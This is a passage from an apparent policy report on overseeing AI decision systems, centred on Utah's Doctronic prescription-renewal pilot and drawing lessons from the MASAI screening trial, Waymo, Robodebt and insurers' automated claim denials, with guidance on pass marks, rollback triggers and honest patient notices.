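Published accounts of the phases differ. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026), citing Politico, reports that Doctronic requires doctors to review the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class. The agreement requires review for only 250 patients in total. Both could be true if the company chose a stricter rule than the state imposed, but only the agreement binds it. The drug list has at least nine classes, so the rule Axios reports would cover at least 2,250 prescriptions. The agreement's 250 patients, spread over 190 drugs, average little more than one per drug.

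Phase two has a similar discrepancy. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the company will sample 10% of cases in that phase, but the agreement requires doctors to review every decision for the next 1,000 patients and starts sampling only in phase three. The state described the phases in the same order as the agreement in an April letter, so the 10% probably comes from phase three. If doctors reviewed 100 patients instead of 1,000 and found no errors, the upper limit on the error rate would be 3% instead of 0.3%. The office's director can amend the plan in writing, so anyone relying on it should ask to see any amendments.

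### The first five months

The state published the first results in May. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a doctor. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, for the other 9%. A second doctor then reviewed that 9%. In 97% of cases, either the first or the second doctor found the renewal appropriate. Doctors judged 31% of the AI's escalations overly cautious.

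Out of 1,000 requests, the AI would recommend about 720 renewals. The first doctor would agree with 655 of them and question 65. The second doctor would agree with the AI on about two thirds of those 65, leaving 22 that neither doctor accepted. The AI would escalate the other 280 requests, about 87 of which would not have needed a doctor.

The 97% is less impressive than it looks. Only renewals that the first doctor questioned went to a second, so the second opinion could raise agreement but not lower it. A second doctor who tossed a coin would have raised it from 91% to 95.5%. For a fair test, the second doctor would also have to review some of the renewals that the first one accepted.

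The state can reasonably reply that doctors disagree among themselves. In the State of Utah's slides, *Healthcare AI*, officials told the medical licensing board that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other. If so, 91% may be about as high as agreement can go, but one doctor's opinion is also an unreliable standard for judging whether the AI was right.

### Why agreement is not accuracy

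The doctors judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If a patient doesn't mention that her kidneys are failing, the AI and the doctor may both miss it and agree on a dangerous renewal. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) lists facts that the prescription record may lack, including recent blood tests, a new pregnancy, and a hospital's decision to stop a drug that still appears as active.

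The office answered that the drug list already excludes medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring. But it also named kidney tests as relevant to metformin, a diabetes drug on the list. It recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their full health records or have a free video appointment, and ask those who decline both why. It left both optional because requiring either would exclude some of the people with the worst access to doctors.

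Agreement can also understate accuracy, since a doctor who asks for an unnecessary blood test counts as disagreeing with a correct renewal. And the doctors were reviewing a finished recommendation, which makes automation bias more likely. Measuring accuracy would require doctors with the full health record to judge a random sample of requests without seeing the AI's answer, and someone to follow up on the patients' outcomes.

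The evidence behind the original approval had the same weakness. Medical Economics (2026) reports that Utah officials relied partly on company data from 500 urgent care cases, in which the AI's treatment plans matched the doctors' 99.2% of the time. Urgent care mostly concerns new complaints, so those cases hardly tested how the AI handles changes since a patient's last appointment, which matter more when renewing a drug for a long-term condition.

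The reviewers in the first five months were Doctronic's own physicians, which could affect the figures even if they were honest. Whether a missing blood test should delay a renewal is a judgement call, and their employer reaches full automation sooner if they decide in the AI's favour. Doctronic also supplied the risk rating for each disagreement. According to the status note in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, about three months after launch, no reported case had been rated worse than "minor-to-moderate risk", and neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident.

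Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of health policy and law, found no plans for an independent evaluation when she examined the pilot, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. The state has since started one. The outside reviewers will add the most if they draw their own random sample from Doctronic's log, because rechecking only the cases where the doctor and the AI disagreed would miss the errors they agreed on.

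### What 250 patients can show

If doctors find no serious error among the first 250 patients, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that serious errors affect fewer than about 1.2% of patients (3 ÷ 250). If the doctors would notice only 60% of serious errors, the limit rises to 2%.

A limit of 1.2% still allows for up to 120 serious errors in 10,000 renewals. An error that affects one renewal in 1,000 has a 78% chance of not appearing among 250 patients. If doctors find no serious errors in phase two either, the 1,250 patients together lower the limit to 0.24%, but such an error would still have a 29% chance of not appearing among them.

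These limits are averages over all the drugs. If 10 of the first 250 patients take a blood thinner and all 10 renewals are sound, the error rate for blood thinners could still be as high as 26%. Early users may also differ from later ones. They may be healthier than average or better at describing their symptoms, and the office acknowledges that it doesn't know how they select themselves.

Rare errors take longer to find in phase three. Suppose the system handles 2,000 renewals a month and makes a serious error in one of every 1,000. Two patients a month would receive a bad renewal, but doctors who check 5–10% of cases would see one only every five to ten months on average. The state would probably hear of the problem first from an injured patient or a pharmacist.

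### The medical board's call for suspension

On 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which advises the state on licensing doctors, called for the immediate suspension of the pilot. Eleven of its 14 members signed the letter. They argued that every refill is a chance to adjust the dose and check for side effects and interactions, so patients who renew without this assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. They also objected that they had learned of the pilot only after it started, although the parties had signed the agreement about ten weeks before the launch.

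The state refused the next day. Officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that doctors were reviewing every refill, so the pilot already met the standard of care. They added that medical professionals had examined the plan before launch, that Doctronic reports every month, and that the state can change or cancel the pilot if it misses safety benchmarks.

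This answers the objection well for the patients using the service in April, but not for phases two and three, when a renewal would reach the pharmacy before any doctor had seen it. The officials wrote that "consistent safety" in phase one must come before the later phases, but they did not define the term.

The office made a better case in its May memorandum by comparing the AI with ordinary practice. Many clinics approve refills from a queue, with little individual review. Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill of up to 30 days, or the quantity last dispensed, without a doctor's authorisation. About 22% of adults in the state have no primary care provider, and failure to take prescribed medicines is associated with an estimated 125,000 deaths a year in the United States. Suspending the pilot could therefore do harm too. But the office concedes that pharmacists and emergency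 doctors meet the patient, and that records matter most for the long-term conditions the AI handles. It also had no robust evidence of benefits at the time of its status note, because it had left most of the work of measuring them to later phases.

The board's protest changed the pilot. The office recommended removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, and adding safeguards for several others. Patients on certain blood thinners, for example, would answer questions about bleeding before each refill, and anyone who answered yes to any of them would be sent to a doctor. The office also told Doctronic to delete a clause denying malpractice liability from its terms of service. The state later reported that it had removed one drug. Minutes from the Utah Medical Board (2026) record that on 21 May its members unanimously ratified the letter and asked for a joint meeting. The two bodies have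 since set up a working group.

Doctors' organisations still oppose automation. In June, the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to resist any move to autonomous renewals without independently validated evidence, including on whether the AI misses significant problems. The company told reporters that it expected to move to fully automated refills soon (ABC News, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, 2026), but about seven months after the launch, Fierce Healthcare still described the pilot as in phase one.

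Utah has meanwhile widened the experiment with new pilots, which include acne care and physical therapy after childbirth, according to Stevens (2026) in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*. The first year of Doctronic's agreement ended in October, and the agreement can be extended once, by up to twelve months. The state has presumably extended it, because *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026) reports that the pilot was still running under such an agreement on 1 December.

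The same blog describes a draft state law of 24 November that would settle part of the dispute over terms. Under the draft, "meaningful review" requires that a licensed clinician evaluate the particular output, and be able to change it, before it reaches the patient. Checking only a sample, checking afterwards, or reviewing with too little time doesn't count. Phases two and three would therefore involve no meaningful review. The state could still allow them, but only under a temporary agreement, which could not waive liability for malpractice.

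### Evidence from a randomised trial

A randomised trial avoids several of Utah's problems because it compares what happens to people, not just what doctors think of the AI's output. In Sweden's MASAI trial of breast screening, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to one of two arrangements between 2021 and 2022. In the standard one, two radiologists read every scan. In the other, AI software rated each scan's risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read the lower-risk scans, and two read the highest-risk ones.

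The main measure was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due. Many of these are cancers that screening missed, so they reveal errors on which the radiologist and the AI agreed. The final results, which Gommers and colleagues (2026) published in *The Lancet*, showed 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, or about 82 cases against 93. The difference could easily be due to chance, but the researchers had set out to show that AI-supported screening was not meaningfully worse, which they had defined beforehand as an increase of no more than 20%. The data ruled out an increase of more than 18%.

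Screening with AI also detected a larger share of cancers (80.5% versus 73.8%) and correctly cleared the same share of women without cancer (98.5%). Radiologists had 44% fewer readings to do. Women were randomly assigned to screening with or without AI, so the two groups should otherwise be similar. The German screening study could not ensure this.

The researchers also set a minimum cancer detection rate for an interim safety check after the first 80,000 women. Screening with AI had to find more than 3 cancers per 1,000 women, and it found 6.1. Utah's agreement names measures but sets no number that the AI has to reach.

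The trial justifies giving the software less authority than the main results might suggest. At least one radiologist read every scan, so the trial supports using the software to replace the second reader for most women, but it can't show that the software could work alone. The trial also took place in one Swedish region with one supplier's software, and more than three years passed between the last screening and the final results, a period in which software can change several times.

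Utah could run a similar trial by randomly assigning willing patients to AI or ordinary renewal, then comparing hospital visits, abnormal blood tests and days without medicine. If 1% of patients normally have a serious problem within the study period, the trial would need about 2,300 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. This is more than the 1,250 patients in the first two phases, but it should be feasible for a service intended to cover a whole state.

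### Evidence from a long operating record

Driverless taxis show how a long record can provide evidence of safety. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, carries passengers in several American cities with nobody at the wheel. Its published safety data cover about 127 million driverless miles through September 2025. The company reported that its cars had roughly 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries, and roughly 80% fewer with any injury, than human drivers over the same distance in the same cities.

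Even this record is too short to establish how often the cars kill people. In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the same reasoning as the rule of three. American drivers caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a driverless fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it did no worse. The evidence on injuries is firmer because injuries are much more common than deaths.

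A fair comparison between the cars and human drivers has to account for differences in crash reporting and road type, as well as miles driven. American regulators require companies to report even many minor crashes involving driverless cars, whereas police never hear about roughly a third of the crashes in which human drivers injure someone. An uncorrected comparison would therefore make human drivers look too safe. Waymo's researchers adjust for this, but their adjustment is an estimate. National averages for human drivers also include motorways and country roads, where the taxis have driven little.

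A fair comparison also depends on which human drivers the cars replace. The average includes drunk or exhausted drivers and people in old cars without automatic braking. A study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re (Di Lillo et al., 2024) compared insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than the average human driver and 90% fewer than drivers of recent cars with modern safety features, so the choice of benchmark made little difference. Insurance claims also help show who was at fault, whereas a count of all crashes includes those in which another driver hits a stationary taxi.

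The record still reflects the work of both AI and people, since remote staff can advise a car that gets stuck. It can also hide a specific fault. In late 2025, the school district in Austin, Texas, complained that Waymo cars had repeatedly passed school buses stopped for children, even after the company updated its software to prevent this. Waymo then issued a recall to correct the software. A low average crash rate did not justify tolerating the fault, just as a good record on blood pressure pills would not justify trusting the AI with flecainide.

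Most services can't copy this method. Crashes are visible and companies must report them, but many wrongful refusals and bad renewals never come to light. A long record also exists only after the public has borne the risk, so it can justify keeping or widening the AI's authority but not granting it in the first place.

### Fixing the terms in advance

The authoriser should choose the pass mark for each stage before seeing any results. If she already knows that agreement is 91%, she can easily decide that 90% is enough. A hospital that wants to show that serious errors occur in fewer than 0.5% of cases could require 940 cases with no more than one serious error. It must also set the number of cases in advance, because a team that checks the results every week and stops when they look good will pass bad systems too often. Drugs or groups of patients with different risks need separate counts.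 The hospital also needs the same blind review of ordinary renewals to know whether 0.5% is better or worse than its doctors' current rate of serious errors.

### Choosing who judges the results

Nobody in the Utah dispute is entirely disinterested. Doctronic gains from automation. The AI office designed the programme, and officials may find it hard to declare their own project a failure, although the state denies having any stake in the outcome. Doctors know most about the risks, but the AI would take over some of their paid work. ABC News describes the programme's overseers as a five-member board of AI specialists with no doctors. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process* provides for outside reviewers with clinical experience, including members of relevant boards, but the medical board still learned about the pilot only after its launch.

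Independent evaluators should therefore apply the pass mark, with access to the log and the right to publish. The authoriser still makes the final decision, but should have to give written reasons for extending the AI's authority against the evaluators' advice. Involving critics before launch takes less work than answering them afterwards. The board's objections led to changes in May that the office could have made the previous autumn.

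### Returning authority to people

Utah's office can end the agreement at any time and for any reason, but no event obliges it to do so. An official who has to act on her own judgement may wait for another month of data. Triggers written in advance make delay harder. For a service like Utah's, they might look like this.

| Event | What changes | When the AI regains authority |
|---|---|---|
| A renewal contributes to serious harm | Doctors approve every renewal of that drug | Someone has found the cause and tested the correction |
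| Disagreements cross the outer drift limit | Doctors approve every renewal | An investigation has explained the change |
| Reviewers miss too many planted errors | The system stays at its current stage and outside doctors repeat the review | Reviewers pass a new test |
| The company reports late or leaves out incidents | No new drugs or patients | An outside audit finds the records complete |

An AI can lose authority over one group of cases while the rest of the service continues. Utah's office recommended removing flecainide from the service because experts thought it too risky, without waiting for an injury. Regulators sometimes have to act more broadly, as California did when it suspended the driverless taxi company Cruise after a crash in 2023.

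A service that has dismissed its reviewing doctors can't return to phase one at short notice, and doctors who have not handled renewals for a year may be slower at them. Stopping the AI abruptly is also dangerous, because a patient who runs out of blood pressure tablets needs another way to get them. The authoriser should pay to keep some reviewers in practice and rehearse the return to human review before an emergency requires it.

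### Deciding what an update does to the count

Utah's agreement provides for regular updates to the system's guidelines and safety settings, and for training it on clinical outcomes, but not for restarting the patient count after these changes. One version could therefore be tested on the first 250 patients and another on the next 1,000. TechTarget reports that Mello warned of this kind of "scope creep", in which a vendor changes a tool after approval without facing the same scrutiny again.

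Doctronic co-founder Adam Oskowitz has already mentioned one such change, telling Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals, since doctors found many escalations overly cautious. But doctors thought 69% of the escalations were right. Suppose that, out of 280 escalated cases, the adjusted system approves 120, including all 87 that doctors considered unnecessary to escalate and 33 that they thought needed a doctor. The 91% agreement rate would not cover these cases, because the earlier version never recommended renewing them.

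Restarting the count after every change would be the safest rule, but it would discourage the company from correcting faults, and a system that changes monthly might never leave phase one. If the count never restarts, the earlier evidence becomes less relevant with each change. A workable compromise is to run the new version on the logged cases from earlier phases and have doctors review every case in which its decision differs from the old version's, which might be 40 out of 1,250.

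This works well for a system that scores a fixed set of facts, such as a loan application. It is less reliable for a chatbot, because a new version may ask questions whose answers aren't in the old log. After a major change to the chatbot, doctors should go back to approving renewals in advance for a new batch of patients. They should do the same when the chatbot starts handling new kinds of drug. Doctronic hopes to add injectable medicines, and its record with tablets won't show whether the AI can tell when a patient is injecting the wrong dose.

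## Telling people how the AI is monitored

An organisation can monitor its AI system well but leave the people the system judges unaware that anyone is checking, or promise them human oversight that barely exists. An authoriser should therefore examine the notice given to these people as carefully as the monitoring, and ask whether those who read it come to trust the system for good reasons.

### What people ask for

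*Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (Yam, Pasquini and Kikuchi, 2026) reports further results from Pew's June survey of US adults. In the survey, 72% considered it extremely or very important that healthcare providers tell them about using AI in their care. More people wanted to know if AI made a diagnosis (81%) than if it ordered a prescription refill (64%) or scheduled an appointment (56%). A hospital that announced every use equally prominently would make the important notices easy to miss. It could cover the scheduling software in a general statement and give patients a separate notice about each diagnosis AI makes.

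Few patients have this information now. In the same survey, 46% weren't sure whether a provider had ever used AI in their care, and only 16% believed that one had. Of that 16%, 22% felt they understood very or extremely well how the provider had used it. That is about 3.5% of all adults surveyed.

Demand for disclosure is just as broad outside medicine. In the Rutgers survey, 76% wanted employers to disclose when AI evaluates workers or applicants, 76% wanted companies to disclose when it makes decisions about customers, and 77% wanted schools to disclose when it evaluates students. Fewer than 6% disagreed with any of these. However, respondents gave up nothing by agreeing, so the figures don't measure what they would sacrifice for disclosure.

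People also want influence, which a notice alone doesn't give them. In the Pew survey, 53% thought they had little or no say over whether a provider used AI in their care. While 63% wanted more say, 21% were comfortable with what they had. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) argues that the central question is whether the person subject to a decision can understand, question and reshape it, as well as whether the official using the AI judges soundly. A notice helps with this only if it arrives while the patient can still refuse or contest something.

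### What raises acceptance

Several experiments have randomly varied how an AI system is described and measured how people respond. Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026), in *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, asked 3,000 US adults to choose between pairs of imaginary clinic visits in which AI diagnosed a rash from a photograph. Zhu (2026), in *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care*, had 340 US patients choose between labels for a smartwatch app that detects an irregular heartbeat.

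In two other experiments, online workers rated the legitimacy of decisions on a scale from −100 to +100. *Governing algorithmic decisions* (Waldman and Martin, 2022) covered government decisions, such as parole and road repairs, and *Are Algorithmic Decisions Legitimate?* (Martin and Waldman, 2022) covered company decisions, such as hiring and insurance claims. In the table, the medical results are changes in how often people chose an option, and the others are changes on the legitimacy scale.

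| What people read | Compared with | Change | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clinician is present | No clinician | +18.4 percentage points | Bracic and colleagues |
| A provider has verified the AI's results | No mention of this | +17.9 percentage points | Zhu |
| The AI outperforms specialists | It does worse than a general practitioner | +32.5 percentage points | Bracic and colleagues |
| The US regulator has approved the AI | It has not | +11.1 percentage points | Bracic and colleagues |
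| The local hospital has certified the AI | It has not | +7.8 percentage points | Bracic and colleagues |
| Safety auditing is proactive | It is reactive | No detectable change | Zhu |
| A professional oversees a government decision | Notice that a computer program decides | +11.1 scale points | Waldman and Martin |
| People can appeal against a company's decision | The same notice | +8.3 scale points | Martin and Waldman |
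| An outside firm audits the company's AI every year | The same notice | +3.0 scale points | Martin and Waldman |
| A professional oversees a company's decision | The same notice | No detectable change | Martin and Waldman |

A gain of 18.4 points means people chose about 59% of the visits with a clinician and 41% of those without. Good performance had the largest effect, which is encouraging because good performance is a reason to rely on the system. But improving the AI from a general practitioner's level to better than a specialist's added only 13.4 points, less than having a clinician did. Respondents may have expected the clinician to make the diagnosis more accurate, or valued her presence for other reasons.

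The effect of mentioning a human overseer varies widely. In the government study, it added 19 points for parole and 13 for health services, but had no detectable effect for filling potholes. In the company study, it added nothing, and in a version that left out the outcome of the decision, it lowered the rating by about 6 points. Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, asked 223 people about a city's search for illegal holiday rentals. Respondents rated a human working with AI as more able and more benevolent than AI alone, but two earlier studies had found no significant difference in how fair people thought such arrangements were. Mentioning an overseer probably matters most for grave decisions, though the studies also differed in wording and setting.

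A right of appeal has more consistent support, especially from people who imagine a decision going against them. When a company's decision went against someone, respondents rated it −4 on average if they read nothing about procedure and +18 if they read that the person could appeal. Different people gave the two ratings, and part of the rise may come from mentioning any procedure at all. The right of appeal made no detectable difference to ratings of decisions in the person's favour. Decisions based partly on race were rated below −30 with or without it.

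Other experiments also suggest that people care about being heard. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) cites a study in which being able to contest a decision made the procedure seem fairer, while human oversight had no detectable effect. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia found that people saw AI judges as less fair than human judges, but that the gap narrowed when the AI judge held a hearing or gave rulings that were easier to understand.

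In the forecasting experiments of Dietvorst and colleagues described earlier, letting people adjust the result raised acceptance by 21 points or more. In *Position*, Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) surveyed 150 Americans about self-driving cars and donor kidney allocation, and more than half thought it essential or very desirable to have ways of adjusting the AI's reasoning. Although patients can't be allowed to set their own place in the kidney queue, they can correct the facts that determine it.

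More than half of the same respondents also wanted truthful explanations, but the evidence that explanations increase acceptance is weak. In one economics experiment reviewed in *Human Trust in AI* (Irlenbusch, 2026), explaining how a hiring algorithm weighed applicants' characteristics did not make people more willing to accept it.

Explanations can also persuade people of the wrong answer. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* describes research from August 2026 in which a language model's explanations raised confidence even when the model was wrong, and people often found vague reasons more convincing. A researcher quoted in Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* says that, for someone with little experience, an explanation "may become part of the evidence that convinces them". A list of the facts the AI used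 is safer than a fluent argument, because a patient can check her own age, symptoms and medicines.

Telling people that they are dealing with an AI can make them less willing to accept it. Irlenbusch describes a field experiment at a truck-sharing platform in which drivers responded 11% less often when a voice chatbot began by identifying itself as AI. Adding humanlike hesitations to its speech reduced the effect. But in a recruitment experiment for technology jobs, telling applicants that AI would evaluate them raised the share of women who completed their applications by about 30 percentage points relative to men. People seem to compare the AI with the human they would otherwise face, and some of these women may have expected a human evaluator to be biased.

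Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe (2025), in *Interaction Context is Key*, combined 89 results from 32 experiments on reducing algorithm aversion and found an average effect of 0.23 standard deviations. On the bell-curve assumption used earlier, a random person who received one of these interventions would be more accepting than a random person who didn't about 56% of the time. Changing the setting in which people meet the algorithm worked best (0.55, or about 65%). The approaches Capogrosso and colleagues consider most promising include telling people how many others found the algorithm useful and describing the task as more objective, neither of which would prevent any wrong decisions.

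### Whether acceptance justifies the monitoring

If people respond equally well to a reviewer who catches most of an AI's errors and one who catches none, their acceptance of the AI is no evidence that the review works. This would weaken the argument that human monitoring is justified because it makes people accept the AI more readily.

The government study comes close to testing this. Waldman and Martin told respondents that between 10% and 50% of the decisions were wrong, and varied this figure independently of whether a professional oversaw them. At the same stated error rate, an overseer added 11.1 points of legitimacy, slightly more than the 10.8 points lost when ten more decisions in every hundred were wrong. An agency could therefore offset the public's reaction to those ten errors by announcing an overseer who prevented none of them. Some respondents may have assumed that the overseer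 would correct mistakes afterwards, which the description didn't rule out. They would have been relying on the overseer's job title, since they were told nothing about what the overseer achieved.

The medical experiments have a similar gap. Bracic and colleagues told people that a clinician would be present, but not that she would check the diagnosis. Nicholson Price, one of the researchers, warns in the University of Michigan's *Patients willing to accept AI as long as doctor is nearby* that health systems shouldn't assume clinicians will have the time, training or skill to oversee individual cases. In Zhu's smartwatch experiment, telling people about a provider's oversight raised acceptance by 10 points among those who knew AI well and by 25 among those less familiar with it, who are probably the least able to judge whether the oversight is any good.

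Defenders of visible human involvement reply that it has value apart from catching errors. Irlenbusch cites an experiment in which people saw a human decision-maker's choice to override an algorithm's score as an act of kindness. Yurrita and colleagues cite legal scholars who see human intervention as protecting dignity. People who consider a decision legitimate are also more willing to comply with it, which matters to courts and agencies that can't enforce every ruling.

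These benefits are real, but the first two depend on a person who can act. A reviewer who can't override a decision can't show kindness that way, and an official who never opens the file adds no consideration for the claimant. Willing compliance is harder to defend as a benefit when the decision is wrong, because a claimant who believes someone checked a wrongful refusal may accept it and never appeal.

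Human contact can comfort a patient even when no human has checked the AI's finding. A hospital can offer that contact honestly if it promises that a doctor will discuss the finding and doesn't imply that the doctor has verified it.

### A vague notice and a useful one

Suppose a hospital uses AI to sort referrals for heart scans into an urgent list, with a wait of two weeks, and a routine list, with a wait of ten. It could send every patient this notice:

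> We use the latest AI to help us provide safe and timely care. Our clinicians oversee all our AI systems, and your care remains in expert hands.

A patient on the routine list can do nothing with this. She can't tell whether AI had any part in her own case, or whether anyone read her doctor's letter. A more useful notice might read:

> You are on the routine list for a heart scan and should have it within ten weeks. An AI system read your doctor's letter and your blood results, and suggested the routine list. It cannot see records from other hospitals. A cardiology nurse then read the letter and agreed. Nurses can change the AI's suggestion, and last year they changed 6 in every 100. We sometimes get this wrong. Last year, cardiologists rechecked 600 randomly chosen patients on the routine list and found that 12, or 2 in every 100, should have been on the urgent list. The rate was about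 the same before we used AI. If you think we have missed something, you or your doctor can call the number on this letter. A cardiologist who had no part in the decision will read your case within two working days and can change the decision. You will keep your place on the list. If your symptoms get worse, seek medical help at once and do not wait for our answer.

A woman who was treated for a heart attack at another hospital now knows that the AI didn't have the record of it, and she can send it. This partly addresses the worry that a machine will overlook what is unusual about her. She also has the name of a role, a deadline and a person with the power to move her.

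The 6 in 100 is an override rate, so the hospital shouldn't publish it without the error rate. The 2 in 100 covers errors left after the nurse's review, and only on the routine list, where a mistake means a dangerous delay. If the hospital had found 18 errors in 600 cases before it used AI, chance could easily explain the fall to 12, so the hospital could fairly say "about the same" but not "safer than before". If the rate is clearly higher for one group, such as women, those patients should get their own figure, because the average would falsely reassure them.

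The hospital also needs enough staff to keep its promise about appeals, or they will become another review in name only. If it puts 1,000 patients a month on the routine list, 5% of them appeal and each appeal takes a cardiologist 20 minutes, the appeals will take about 17 hours a month.

Patients may not read or understand so much information. In the smartwatch experiment, 84% found the labels easy to understand, but 78% of the participants had at least a bachelor's degree. The hospital should try its notice on patients who find reading harder, and ask them afterwards what the AI did, who can change the decision and how to appeal. If many can't answer, the notice has failed, even if they liked it.

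A split-sample survey like those described earlier can show whether people's trust depends on how well the system performs. For the imaginary hospital, one version of the notice would give an error rate of 2 in 100 and another 10 in 100, and half the copies of each would mention the nurse's review. If mentioning the review changes people's trust a lot and the error rate barely changes it, the wording about review produces confidence that the figures don't support. The hospital should then describe what the nurse's review achieves, using the results of its own tests with planted errors.

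A franker notice may well make some patients less willing to accept the AI, but the hospital shouldn't go back to the vague one for that reason. It should look at who refuses and why, and whether the appeals uncover real mistakes. It also has to keep the figures current. If the AI is updated, or nurses have less time for each letter, the notice should say that the error rate is unknown until someone measures it again.

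## Responding when the AI or its monitoring fails

A published error rate can stop being true because the AI gets worse or because the people who review its decisions stop checking them.

### Signs of nominal review

Human review may be only nominal if reviewers spend just seconds on each case, almost never override the AI, lack the information behind its output, or are penalized for disagreeing with it. Each of these signs can also have an innocent explanation.

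In 2023, ProPublica reported that doctors at Cigna, an American health insurer, had refused more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna replied that its software was a simple tool for matching billing codes and did not use AI. If a plan never covers a certain test for a certain diagnosis, the doctor may have nothing to read, but then the insurer shouldn't present the refusal as the doctor's medical judgement. An auditor should compare the time spent on a check with the time a careful person needs for it. Comparing one figure with a payslip may take 20 seconds, while reviewing a parole file takes hours.

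Whether a lack of overrides is suspicious depends on how often the AI is wrong. Suppose a reviewer has handled 500 cases without an override. If the AI is wrong in 2% of cases and she normally catches 60% of its errors, the chance of no overrides is (1 − 0.02 × 0.6)⁵⁰⁰, or about 1 in 400, so she has probably stopped checking. If the AI is wrong in only 0.2% of cases, the chance is 55%, and her record is not suspicious. The AI's error rate should come from a random sample of cases, not from her own approvals.

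Missing information is the easiest sign to check, since an auditor can sit at the reviewer's desk and try to decide a case from what is on the screen. The reviewer needs information about the case more than about the software. For example, a radiologist who can see the scan can disagree with the AI without knowing how it calculated its score. Reviewers may also have the information they need and not use it, like the loan reviewer who never opened the payslip.

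Performance targets may contain hidden penalties for disagreeing with an algorithm. InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* cites a report by the health news site STAT that managers at UnitedHealth, another American insurer, wanted staff to keep patients' rehabilitation stays within 1% of the length an algorithm had forecast, which is less than five hours for a 20-day forecast. A target for the average of many patients would leave more room for individual judgement than a target for each one. Managers may also have good reason to correct someone who overrides the algorithm carelessly. The arrangement becomes suspect when reviewers face worse consequences for a wrong override than for a wrong approval, or when only overrides require a written explanation.

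### Robodebt

Robodebt was an Australian government scheme, started in 2015, to recover overpaid benefits. The lawyer Raymond Sun notes in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* that it was not technically AI. The system compared the income people had reported each fortnight with their annual income in tax records. If the two didn't match and the person sent no further evidence, it divided the annual figure by 26 and treated the result as their income in every fortnight. Suppose a woman earns $13,000 in the first half of the year, loses her job, and claims benefits for the second half. The system would record her income as $500 in every fortnight, including the 13 in which she earned nothing, so she would appear to owe money.

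Officials could have seen the fault before the scheme began. According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the report* of the later royal commission, officials had seldom used averaging before, and usually with the person's agreement and other evidence of a steady income. In 2014, the department that would run the scheme found that just over 95% of debts calculated by averaging differed from the amount staff calculated by hand. Government lawyers warned the same year that such debts might not be lawful. The department went ahead anyway and stopped having staff review each mismatch. By late 2016, it was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, according to the legal magazine LSJ.

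Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, raised concerns with her supervisors in early 2016. In January 2017 she wrote to the head of the department, who failed to engage with her concerns. By then, public criticism was intense. The responsible minister added a manual step for staff before the system averaged anyone's income, but kept the averaging, so staff were back in the process but could not correct its main error. The government stopped relying on averaging alone only in November 2019, after its Solicitor-General had advised on the scheme's legality, and closed the scheme in June 2020.

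The scheme saved about A$406 million and cost about A$971 million, not counting the latest compensation. The commission also heard from the mothers of two young men who had died by suicide after receiving debt notices. Several people had noticed the fault, but those who understood it couldn't stop the scheme. That power belonged to people who had promised the government savings. Sun's summary of the commission's main message, "There should have been a human in the loop", therefore understates the problem.

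### Insurers' automated denials

In the UnitedHealth case, the parties still dispute what the reviewers did. Patients and their families sued in November 2023 over nH Predict, a program that forecasts how much care a patient will need after leaving hospital. They allege that UnitedHealth and its subsidiary naviHealth used the program in place of doctors to end coverage too early. Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case* quotes a company spokesperson as saying that the tool is only a guide and that coverage decisions follow Medicare criteria and the patient's plan.

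No court has yet decided who is right. A US Senate investigation found that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for this kind of care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and the program, according to the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026). The timing suggests a connection, but the higher refusal rate isn't enough to show whether the program made the decisions or whether they were wrong.

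The judge dismissed several claims because federal law overrides them, but let the contract claims proceed. UnitedHealth's plan documents had promised that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. A company may therefore have to prove that it kept even a vague promise of human involvement. In March 2026, the court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents about the program's purpose, staff incentives and the work of its internal AI Review Board, but not the source code. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gives the patients until 31 December 2026 to ask to represent everyone affected, and schedules the case to be ready for trial around 6 December 2027.

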